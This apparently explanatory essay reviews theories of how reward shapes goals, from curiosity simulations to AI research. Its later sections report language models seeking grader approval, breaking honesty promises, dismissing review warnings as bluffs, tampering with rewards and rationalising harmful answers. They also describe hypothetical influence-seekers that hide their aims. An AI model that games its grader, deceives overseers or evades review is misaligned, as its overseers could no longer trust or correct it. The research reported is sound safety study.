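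In one simulation, a bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, out of sight until the bird reached it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. Singh and colleagues compared three kinds of bird:

| What the bird found rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
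|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it had not taken recently in the same place | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one rewarded for nothing, because it expected to find food where it had found food before and got stuck. The best reward function gave nearly seven times as much weight to neglected actions as to eating. With this function, the bird moved through the corridors systematically, which made up for its poor understanding of worms.

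In another simulation, the agent had to learn to open boxes to get food. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made being hungry less unpleasant whenever a box was half open. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, so they had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

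These results give defenders of built-in curiosity a better argument than the observation that monkeys seem to have it. They also limit how many built-in rewards a theorist can propose, since each must have raised fitness across many ancestral environments. A reward for exploring easily meets this condition, unlike a reward for collecting stamps. The simulations are less open-ended than they sound, though. For the bird, the researchers supplied just two ingredients, eating and neglected actions, and chose the second because they expected exploration to help. The search therefore determined only how much weight to give curiosity.

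Evolution could explain in this way why a botanist likes finding things out, but not why she studies mosses. Singh and colleagues leave such particulars to what an individual learns during its lifetime. In their box simulation, for example, the reward for opening boxes was inborn, and the agent learned where the boxes were. To explain a forty-year interest in mosses, we still need to know how a general liking for finding things out becomes a particular aim.

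### From bodily set points to goals

*Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, starts from what it calls the "reward paradox". Nothing in nature awards points the way a video game does. Animals get only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and have to work out for themselves what these are worth. The paper proposes that people acquire new set points as they learn. Besides hunger and thirst, a person might keep track of her financial security, moral worth or professional standing, each with a level she wants to reach. Reward is again the reduction in distance from her set points, now measured across all her goals.

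The proposal's main example is a schoolgirl choosing a career. A planner that maximised reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. The schoolgirl instead decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for her exams and staying home from parties. The example describes a higher-order goal well.

Juechems and Summerfield's main experimental evidence comes from a game in which people stocked virtual zoos with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Players gave about equal weight to the size of an offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The choices alone are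 weak evidence, since a player who cared only about money would also have balanced the zoo. The brain activity is more informative, but Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, partly because both animals ultimately earned players money.

They do not claim that every reward comes from a goal. They attribute buying shoes on impulse and eating dessert when full to liking alone.

People can adopt and abandon goals, but they can't change a bodily set point by deciding to need less water. This difference is a problem for the proposal. Suppose the schoolgirl is 10 units away from being a lawyer. If adopting the goal counts as a change in distance, she immediately gets a reward of −10, and all her years of study only bring the total back to zero. With discounting, her total is negative. She would do better never to adopt the goal, and if she already had it, she could get a reward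 of 10 immediately by giving it up. Some people do feel relief when they abandon an ambition, but if reward worked only this way, nobody would have ambitions.

If only movement towards a goal counts, and changes of goal do not, the opposite problem is that easy goals would give her an endless supply of reward, much as free self-reward threatened to do in Ainslie's theory. She could decide to touch the door, touch it, be rewarded, and then decide to touch the window. In either case, something besides distance must determine which goals she adopts and keeps.

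Standard theory says that people choose goals for the reward they bring. Juechems and Summerfield note that this becomes circular if reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that some goals are means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising. They also suspect that people choose goals partly arbitrarily and partly from their sense of who they are, but they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

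### How far back the explanation has to go

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that this gap is part of a longer regress. It responds to Abel and colleagues (2024), who questioned three assumptions of reinforcement learning, including that maximising a single number captures everything we mean by a goal. Standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Theories of bodily need derive reward from set points and attribute the set points to evolution. But evolution presupposes organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon argue that the explanation can't end there either.

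They think the regress ends in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Unlike a candle flame, which burns up the fuel it depends on, a living thing uses energy to preserve itself. Their model of the simplest possible agent combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, a by-product of these reactions assembles into a shell that keeps the molecules together. Either process alone would soon stop, but each creates the conditions the other needs, and the whole system can repair itself after damage. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting even if no one has given it a goal.

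Even if this is right, it explains why organisms with needs exist, but not why a particular person studies mosses. Hamidi and Deacon say that their account is not sufficient for a theory of human agency. The regress is also less damaging for bodily needs than they imply. Physiologists can measure the set point for body temperature, and a theory that predicts behaviour from it is useful even if nobody knows how life began. The problem is more serious for abstract goals, because often the only evidence that a person has the set point "mastery of mosses" is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

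Hamidi and Deacon's most useful suggestion for lasting goals is that something like natural selection may take place inside a single brain. On this hypothesis, patterns of neural activity, which could include reward functions, copy themselves with variations and compete. Singh and colleagues' search for good rewards could then happen within one lifetime. A person might try out several interests in her twenties and keep the one that served her best. But Hamidi and Deacon have not shown that this happens, and they would still have to define "served her best".

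### Choosing goals for the surprise they promise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing goals, using an agent that works on two levels. On the lower level, the agent pursues one goal by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. On the upper level, it decides which goal to pursue using a *subjective function*, a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own features, such as its current expectations. Two agents in the same situation can therefore choose different goals.

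His main example of such a function is *expected prediction error*. The agent prefers goals that are likely to turn out better than it now predicts. Let V be the discounted reward the agent would really obtain by pursuing a goal, and V̂ its present estimate of V. The prediction error at each step is δ = r + γV̂′ − V̂, where V̂′ is the estimate for the next situation, as in the temporal-difference rule. The upper level adds up the errors it expects:

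U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

E is the average over what might happen. The sum telescopes, as the drives did, leaving the reward obtained minus the reward predicted at the start. This requires the agent to hold its estimates fixed, or nearly fixed, during the calculation.

A learner that simply chose the goal with the highest value would keep going back to the nearest easy one. Having found the way out of a maze, Gershman remarks, it would stay at the exit or keep retracing its route. An agent that follows U loses interest once it knows how to reach a goal, because V̂ has caught up with V. It also ignores goals that it rightly considers hopeless, since both numbers are then close to 0. But people do not drop everything they have mastered, so Gershman adds a version that mixes U with ordinary value:

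αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The weight α runs from 0, where only surprise counts, to 1, where only value counts. It is a different quantity from the learning rate α used earlier. In this invented example, a woman is choosing between four goals:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Score if α = 0.2 | Score if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prayer she has said for forty years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
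| A difficult group of mosses | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A perpetual-motion machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poetry, for which she overrates her talent | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

She chooses the mosses if α is low and the prayer if α is above about 0.57. Once she has mastered the mosses, their V̂ rises to 0.6 and their U falls to 0, so she will look for something new if her α is low.

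The table depends on her being able to tell V from V̂. But if she knew the mosses were worth 0.6 to her, why would she still estimate them at 0.2? One answer is that V̂ reflects her present skill, while she has learned from experience that she usually improves more than she expects. She can then expect a pleasant surprise without knowing what it will be. Gershman says the agent has to anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but he has not yet worked out a practical algorithm for this.

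He and Ainslie explain differently why free self-reward fails. On his proposal, a person who could make every moment maximally rewarding would soon expect it, so her estimate V̂ would equal V everywhere and U would be 0. For Ainslie, free self-reward fails because her appetite has had no time to grow. The two accounts make different predictions about rest. A Sudoku solver who is tired of puzzles tonight is eager again tomorrow, which fits an appetite that recovers. Expected prediction error does not explain why she comes back, because her estimates should not change overnight.

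An agent can also cheat by lowering V̂, which raises U even if nothing else changes. If the woman convinces herself that she is bad at mosses, so that V̂ falls from 0.2 to 0, the U of mosses rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Students do something similar when they insist before an exam that they are going to fail. Gershman points out that an agent that inflated its errors by learning more slowly would obtain less reward, but someone who is only pessimistic can keep learning as fast as before. He suggests in a note that people may differ in how prone they are to self-deception, depending on their α.

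### Surprise as an explanation of what people choose

Gershman supports his theory with other researchers' findings, and those about play are the most relevant to goals. In one experiment, 4- and 5-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to make a game of it tended to jump. In a similar experiment with a box of stickers at the end of a spiral path, all the children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, and most of those told to play followed the spiral. Gershman thinks children at play choose goals with less predictable outcomes, which teach them about their own abilities. But the children may just like jumping. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by seeing whether children lose interest in a jump once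 they can make it every time.

The theory also covers the wish to know things in advance. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test. Gershman attributes the avoidance to this optimism, which means they can expect the test to bring bad news. Pigeons preferred an option that gave half as much food when coloured lights told them early whether the food was coming. He suggests that their estimates were too pessimistic, because a long delay between light and food makes rewards hard to judge. The preference does appear mainly with long delays, which supports his explanation. But unless researchers measure the estimates separately, the theory can explain either seeking or avoiding information, whichever they observe.

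Some of Gershman's other evidence fits older ideas just as well. He takes the fact that people enjoy a food less after eating a lot of it as a sign that reaching a goal removes the incentive. Keramati and Gutkin's rule attributes the same finding to reduced hunger, and it also explains why the food tastes good again the next day. In a gambling study, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. This suggests that pleasant surprises feel good, but not that people choose their goals to get them.

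### What remains unexplained

Gershman lists five features of a good subjective function. It should lead the agent to cover many goals, move on promptly from those it has achieved, and reuse calculations the agent already makes. It should also be hard to cheat and should not depend heavily on how a modeller describes the agent's situation. These are good reasons for an engineer to build an agent this way, but they do not show that evolution did the same to people. Hamidi and Deacon object that adding curiosity to a machine only replaces one human-designed objective with another. The same objection applies to expected prediction error, because we would still need to explain what fixes the rule for choosing goals.

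Moving the question back can still be progress. A theorist who gives each pursuit its own set point has to explain the set points for mosses, stamps and chess separately. Under Gershman's proposal, she has to explain only one rule, and the person's history accounts for the differences between pursuits. In Singh and colleagues' simulation of a bird, the best reward function depended mostly on the bird's own past actions, which shows how evolution could produce such a rule. The explanation is not circular, because evolution selects a general rule for choosing goals, the rule and a person's experience determine her goal, and the goal determines what she finds rewarding.

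A defender of ordinary reward learning could accept all this. Gershman concedes that any two-level agent can be redescribed as a one-level agent by counting its goals and expectations as part of its situation. He argues for two levels on practical grounds, because an agent that has settled on a goal has far fewer possibilities to consider. He also thinks some decisions, such as having a child, change what a person finds rewarding so radically that describing them as moves towards a fixed reward is misleading.

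Gershman's rule has more trouble explaining why people keep a goal once they have it. He cites Bruce Masters, who had visited 46,495 pubs by 2014, as an example of people choosing arbitrary goals and then pursuing them efficiently. But the last few thousand pubs probably held few surprises. Gershman could say that the goal was the record and not the pubs, or that Masters had a high α. He does not yet have an independent way to measure α, so he can choose a value after the fact to fit almost any degree of persistence. Two-level agents may also persist with poor goals because they do not reconsider them at every step, and Gershman cites experiments in which people stick with poor goals.

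If mastering mosses has become a set point for the botanist, she will keep studying them after she retires and loses her salary, until she has mastered them. If she works for surprise, she will continue for as long as the mosses surprise her. Both versions of this view therefore allow a goal to outlast the outside reward that first supported it, which simple secondary reward does not. Neither easily explains why a botanist who can already name every moss in the district would still go out to look at them each Sunday. She has reached her set point and has little left to learn, so her walks must satisfy some other need, or she must value the mosses for a reason that neither version supplies.

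## The view that reward shapes goals without becoming the goal

The botanist may go out on Sundays simply because she cares about mosses. Reward could explain how she came to care about them without being her goal. A teacher's praise, for example, might have strengthened her childhood habit of looking closely at walls and tree stumps, and the habit might have grown into an interest that no longer depends on praise.

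Theorists often expect reward to play two roles, which de Font Reaulx described in a 2026 philosophy talk as the signal an organism learns from and the thing it tries to achieve. Several writers on AI think that reward provides the learning signal, but that the learner may end up trying to achieve something else.

### What reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that an evening with friends would be fun. If none of those thoughts was about reward, no thought about reward becomes stronger.

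Turner's main example is an AI agent that learns to put trash in a bin because a person presses a reward button whenever it does. Suppose the agent later works out what the button does and could press it itself. Turner thinks it would have two reasons not to. Training has strengthened its computations about trash but none about the button, so it isn't motivated to press it. The agent can also foresee that pressing the button would reinforce that behavior, and that it would then stop putting trash away. An agent that cares about trash would want to prevent that.

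Turner has in mind *policy-gradient* training, which adjusts a program's tendencies to act directly. In a simple version, each action has a strength h, and its probability p is proportional to e^h. When the program takes an action and receives reward R, the strength of that action rises by αR(1 − p), where α is the learning rate. The strength of every other action falls by αR times its own probability. Suppose that α and R are both 1 and that the agent twice happens to collect trash:

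| | Collects trash | Wanders about | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| After one rewarded collection | 72.7% | 26.5% | 0.9% |
| After two | 81.9% | 17.4% | 0.7% |

Pressing the button would have brought just as much reward, but the agent becomes less likely to press it because reward strengthens only the actions the agent has taken. The argument depends on what the agent does early on. If it had pressed the button by chance on its first turn, the probability of pressing would have risen from 1% to 4.3%, and further presses would have raised it more. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

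Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the most rewarding behaviour. Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to people, because if they did, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine. The proofs assume that the learner tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent.

Another objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that pursue it. Turner points out that training selects equally for whatever coincides with reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. This reply shows that selection alone doesn't settle what an agent will pursue, but not that reward is less likely than red things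 to become the agent's goal.

Turner grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that most care about it a little. He suspects that most people would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating it than eat it without the pleasure. But he claims that reward will not be the main thing a trained agent pursues.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the program does not use a model of the world to plan. The limit matters here because people do plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner argued in 2022 that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He has since conceded that a language model may already have such thoughts, because it is trained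 on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

### Desires in an agent that plans

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like a brain, had already described planning agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay Turner quotes. Such an agent learns a model of the world, which it uses to imagine plans, and a value function, which scores them. It has to rely on these learned scores because it can't find out how much reward a plan brings until it carries the plan out.

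Byrnes compares this to a demon editing an agent's desires. The demon knows how much reward arrives but understands nothing about the world. If the agent rated something's desirability at 10 and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. This is the same prediction-error rule, applied to what the agent wants when it plans.

Desires therefore attach to concepts, such as candy, friendship or a finished proof. "My own reward signal" is also a concept, and an agent that understands itself might come to desire it. Byrnes calls this a drive to wirehead, which means to get reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing the task. An agent with a weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive wants only reward. He thinks nearly all people have at most a weak drive.

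One of his reasons is that credit goes to whichever concept predicts the reward first, an effect psychologists have long known in animals as *blocking*. Suppose a young mathematician learns that a finished proof brings a reward of 10, so the idea of a proof gains a value of 10. Years later she reads that a certain pattern of brain activity accompanies each of her proofs. The pattern predicts the reward equally well, but the idea of a proof already predicts all of it, so the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0 and the pattern gains no value. If she had learned about both at once, with each starting at 0, a rule that divides credit evenly would have given each a value of 5.

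Timing is another reason to expect a weak drive for reward. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the unexpected reward, the thought of the reward itself comes too late to receive much. Byrnes does not claim that these reasons rule out a strong drive.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would bring plenty of reward, but their value function gives the plan a low score, and they act on that score. Some people also change their own reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

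Byrnes wrote the essay to criticise a proposal by Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, to reward AI agents for measurable results such as a user's exam marks or sleep. He expects such an agent to cooperate with people only when it gains from doing so. Because its reward depends only on results, the agent is punished for lying only when it is caught, and he thinks it would learn to avoid getting caught. He thinks people differ because their reward functions include innate social drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves.

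Byrnes adds that people can receive reward just by thinking. Someone confused by a remark may realise an hour later that it was a compliment, and gets the reward then. He similarly explains pride as the reward for imagining how one's friends and idols would react. This idea is close to endogenous reward, but Ainslie thinks a person can attach such reward to almost anything, while Byrnes ties it to an inborn wish for approval. On Byrnes's account, a botanist alone with an unidentified moss may be enjoying an imagined colleague's reaction.

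Byrnes also suggests that such drives may last because the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only while people are physically present. Years of absence would then not teach a woman to stop caring about a distant friend. If the brain did something similar for other interests, a goal could survive long after its original support had gone. But Byrnes applies the idea only to social feelings, and he says that nobody yet knows how this part of the human reward function works.

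### Why training might produce reward-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes the opposing case that reward can become the goal. An agent that pursues whatever its training rewards can use that one aim in every task, instead of needing separate aims for trash, correct code and polite answers. Every task reinforces the general aim, while only tasks with trash reinforce an interest in trash. The general aim is also simple, which may help it survive training.

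Redwood Research extends this argument to a family of aims it calls *fitness-seeking*, where fitness means keeping influence over the AI's later behaviour. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current *episode*, the stretch of activity that shares one reward. Another agent might want each action to be reinforced as much as possible. An *influence-seeker* wants to be the pattern that controls the AI once people are using it, even if that means giving up reward now. All three could behave equally well in training.

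An agent might also seek reward as a means to a distant goal, such as gaining power after training. Such an agent needs an extra step of reasoning, from the distant goal to the need for a high score. Redwood Research suggests that if training never uses that step, it might disappear, leaving an agent that seeks the score itself. The argument is plausible but speculative, and Redwood Research says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

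Turner thinks the history of reinforcement matters most, and that an early interest in trash can block a later interest in reward. Redwood Research puts more weight on which aims perform best across all of training. An early interest is safe from being replaced if the agent never tries pursuing reward. It is less safe if training covers thousands of tasks, because a general strategy like pursuing reward then has many chances to be reinforced.

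### Do language models seek reward?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what language models believed about their *graders*, the automated programs that score a model's output. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. They chose styles of roughly equal merit, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

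This design addresses a problem with inferring models' motives from their stated reasoning, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

Across 14 coding evaluations, OpenAI's o3 became more likely to side with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The versions tested were saved at different points during that training, before any safety training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance between them changed little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

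In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either figure alone.

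A similar effect appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the original model and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on o3, in which a hint indicates that an odd number will earn reward although the instructions ask for something else. The model followed the hint more often late in training than it had earlier. This increase occurred when the hint referred to a "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it referred to a "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't just copying any conspicuous hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it dismissed the warning as a bluff. The released version of o3, which also had safety training,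 followed the hint less.

These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, in which training leaves a model interested in its tasks and indifferent to how it is scored. They do not refute his narrower claim that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal itself. Anthropic's study of reward tampering distinguishes exploiting a flaw in what trainers reward, as when a model overpraises a user's poem, from tampering with the signal, as when a model rewrites its own reward to return a perfect score of 100. Højmark and colleagues' models mostly had the chance to please a grader, not to tamper with its output.

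Researchers also cannot yet tell whether such a model wants approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both a model that values reward and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. In the discussion of the toy test, one researcher took the late version's open defiance as a sign that it cared only about reward in the current episode, since a model with a hidden plan would have been more careful. Another replied that this openness proved little, because the model might reasonably expect no serious consequences.

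### A drug for mathematicians

Suppose a chemist offers a mathematician a pill that gives her exactly the feeling of having proved a major theorem. The pill triggers as much reward as a real proof would, and she believes that it works. If reward has always been her goal, she should take it. Many mathematicians would probably refuse, although no experiment has tested this.

On Turner's account, the mathematician's career has strengthened thoughts about lemmas, counterexamples and the theorem. A plan to swallow a pill contains none of these, so little in her training draws her to it. She can also foresee that the pill would reinforce taking pills, and she would refuse it for the same reason the other agent leaves its button alone. But if most people would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza, Turner has to explain why a theorem is different. Perhaps the difference is that eating is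 mostly about the taste, while doing mathematics involves years of thinking about something outside oneself.

In Byrnes's account, a mathematician might refuse a pill that would make her feel she had proved a theorem. Suppose her value function scores the feeling of triumph at +3 and the idea of faking a proof at −4, giving the pill a total value of −1. An evening of work on the theorem has a value of 6, so she prefers to work. If a friend slips her the pill and it brings a reward of 10, the prediction error is 10 − (−1) = 11. At a learning rate of 0.5, the pill's value rises to 4.5, and she still prefers to work. A second dose with the same reward raises its value to 7.25, and she now prefers the pill. Her initial refusal therefore protects her goal only if she avoids repeated exposure to the pill, which gives her a good reason to keep it out of reach.

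Reward-seeking could also explain her refusal. If the pill brings a reward of 10 today but dulls her for the next hundred days, so that each brings 1 instead of 2, taking it lowers her total reward by 90. A person who cared only about reward would refuse it, provided she looked far enough ahead. A fair test must therefore remove such losses and have her choose between proving the theorem with no feeling of triumph and having the feeling without proving the theorem. A pure reward-seeker would choose the feeling.

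The offer resembles what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully give an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker should decline, because taking the reward would reveal its aim and lead the developers to remove it. A mathematician who wanted above all to remain who she is might refuse the pill for a similar reason. Her refusal is therefore strong evidence that she is not simply pursuing reward, but it does not show that she cares about theorems.

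Ainslie's theory suggests another explanation, since a triumph she can have at any time should soon be worth very little to her. This explanation works if the pill's effect depends on her appetite for triumph. If the pill triggers reward directly, as some drugs do, her appetite gives her less protection, and she needs one of the other reasons.

### Would such a goal last?

Under the policy-gradient rule, a goal can unexpectedly last after its reward stops. The simple value learner lowers its estimate towards 0 when this happens, but the policy-gradient update is multiplied by the reward, R, so when R is 0 nothing changes. If the botanist chooses each evening between mosses and television, and neither brings any reward, her tendency to choose mosses stays the same.

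If television brings a small reward, her interest in mosses weakens, but only on evenings when she watches television. Someone who chooses mosses 99% of the time seldom does, so her tendency to choose them takes roughly eight times as many evenings to fall to 50% as it would if she had started at 90%. A strong enough tendency can therefore last for years after its reward has gone, as long as nothing else takes its place. Animals do stop pressing a lever when the food stops, but part of the reason may be the effort of pressing, which acts as a negative reward.

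Byrnes's planning agent has less protection, because the demon keeps editing what it finds desirable. If mosses stop bringing reward of any kind, their desirability should fall, unless the brain suspends that learning. But the agent can care about how the demon changes it. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who notices such a change early can act against it, for instance by avoiding the drug or the company that causes it. Goals that a person cares about keeping may therefore last longer than tastes.

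A language model in training usually can't take such steps. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the small model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. They trained it on documents about the rules and examples of following them, and then by reinforcement. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did. They then rewarded it for breaking the rule against harm whenever a harmful request was phrased as a mathematics problem.

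After 60 steps of this new training, the model that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps the two were about equal. Rewarding the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but still left the model giving harmful answers to 65% of the requests. Training on the rules without the one against harm slowed the change about as much, so that rule did not cause the slowdown. Including reasons with the rules also made little difference.

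The model with rules did differ in how it justified its harmful answers. Of these answers, 92% followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. This resembles the person who breaks her own rule by deciding that today doesn't count. Some effects of the earlier training survived. The model lied only slightly more than before, and after separate training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, it still cheated less than the original model on unrelated written tasks.

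These results make it hard to believe that a goal will resist later training merely because reward once shaped it. But they come from a small model that had only recently learned its rules. The model also could not choose its training, unlike a botanist, who can avoid a job that would pay her to be careless.

A reward-seeking aim should be harder to train away. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward behaves the same as one that shares its developers' aims, so training doesn't penalise it. New training may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward, in which case its behaviour would change with every new grader while its aim stayed the same. Similarly, a person who studied mosses only for the reward would be unlikely to develop a lasting interest in them, because she would drop them as soon as something else was more rewarding.

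Redwood Research doubts that the aim of getting reward would survive prolonged reflection. The idea of reward gives little guidance to an agent that completely controls its own reward. An agent that wants only a high score now also has no reason to preserve that desire, whereas an agent with even a weak long-term aim has a reason to preserve that aim. Similarly, a mathematician who lived mostly for each day's thrill but cared a little about finishing her book might decide on reflection to arrange her life around the book.

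## Do distant goals run on reward felt now? Evidence from people

Suppose the botanist finishes entry 400 of 800 in her guide to the country's mosses and feels a small satisfaction as she ticks it off. If ordinary reward learning is enough, the tick is rewarding because it predicts the finished book and whatever the book will bring her. If goals determine what is rewarding, the tick is rewarding because she has chosen to write the guide and is now one entry closer. If Ainslie is right, the tick is an occasion for reward that she generates herself.

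All of these explanations predict that she will work tonight, but they differ on what happens if the final outcome loses its value, which psychologists call *devaluation*. Suppose her publisher goes bankrupt and she is certain that the book will never appear. If ticks are rewarding only because they predict the book, they should become worthless. This would happen immediately if she thinks ahead, and gradually over several entries if she doesn't. If her chosen goal makes progress rewarding, ticks should keep their value until she gives up the goal.

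Ainslie's prediction is less definite, because he makes an exception for work that long habit has made singular. His theory gives clearer predictions about how the ticks' value depends on the way she earns them. If she could award them to herself whenever she liked, they should lose their value as rewards even with a publisher waiting. If she earned twenty in one evening, the last should be less rewarding than the first, and a rest should restore some of the lost reward.

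Psychologists designed most of the relevant experiments for other purposes, and few devalue anything, but several show whether people get reward from something other than the final outcome.

### A reason to walk

*Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) reports the chocolate experiment that Ainslie cites as evidence that people want a pretext. Students could hand in their paperwork nearby or walk to a distant drop-off point. Those who stayed nearby had nothing to do for 15 minutes because they had put their belongings aside, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013). When both places offered the same milk and dark chocolates, 32% of the students walked, compared with about 59% when each place had only one kind.

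There were 98 students, according to *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* (Jarrett, 2010). If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference of 27 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

But the chocolate may have been more than a pretext. The two kinds could be equally popular overall even if individual students preferred one. Someone who preferred dark chocolate had a small but real reason to walk when the dark chocolate was far away. If 32% would have walked anyway, only 40% of the others needed to walk for the chocolate to produce the result, and about half of the others would have had their favourite at the far end. An ordinary preference for one chocolate could therefore explain the whole effect.

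Hsee and his co-authors also gave students a bracelet and let them either sit idle for 15 minutes or take it apart and rebuild it. Most of those who could only restore the original design sat idle, but those who could make a second, equally attractive design tended to rebuild it. A taste for one kind of chocolate can't explain this result, but curiosity about the second design could, so it doesn't show that students were generating their own reward.

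Ainslie also takes the walkers' better mood as a sign that the pretext itself added value. A second experiment counts against this. The experimenters told each student where to go and offered identical chocolates in both places, and the students sent on the walk were still happier than those who waited. The walkers had no reason to walk except the instruction, so their better mood probably came from being active. Ainslie could still hold that a pretext makes walking more rewarding, since reward need not feel pleasant, but his only evidence would then be the students' choices.

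People may also know that activity would make them happier and still sit idle. When the researchers described the first experiment to 52 other people, most predicted that the walkers would be happier, according to Live Science's *Why We Can't Sit Still*. Hsee and his co-authors suggest that people dread idleness but need a justification for being busy, and that many goals may mainly provide one. This resembles Ainslie's view of practical goals, but a built-in dislike of idleness would be enough to explain it, without people generating reward.

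### Attention when nobody marks the answers

Even very important outcomes can fail to hold people's attention. Ainslie gives the example of observers watching radar screens for enemy aircraft, whose vigilance has often lapsed. He takes this as a further sign that people need reward from moment to moment. The lapses could also come from fatigue, which would affect observers however rewarding the task was.

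Heyman and Moncaleano (2020), in *Behavioral psychology's matching law describes the allocation of covert attention*, tested whether attention follows the same rule as behaviour that earns food. The *matching law* states that the share of behaviour an animal gives to an option equals the share of its rewards that come from it:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behaviour directed at the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards obtained from them. A pigeon that gets 30 of its 40 food deliveries by pecking the left disk should make about 75% of its pecks there.

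Heyman and Moncaleano showed 64 people two small images, one above the other, so briefly that they could use the information in only one. One image was the target, and before each trial people had to decide where to attend. Their only objective guide was how often each image had been the target. Although the procedure gave no explicit reward, the matching law described their attention as accurately as it describes the pecking of hungry pigeons.

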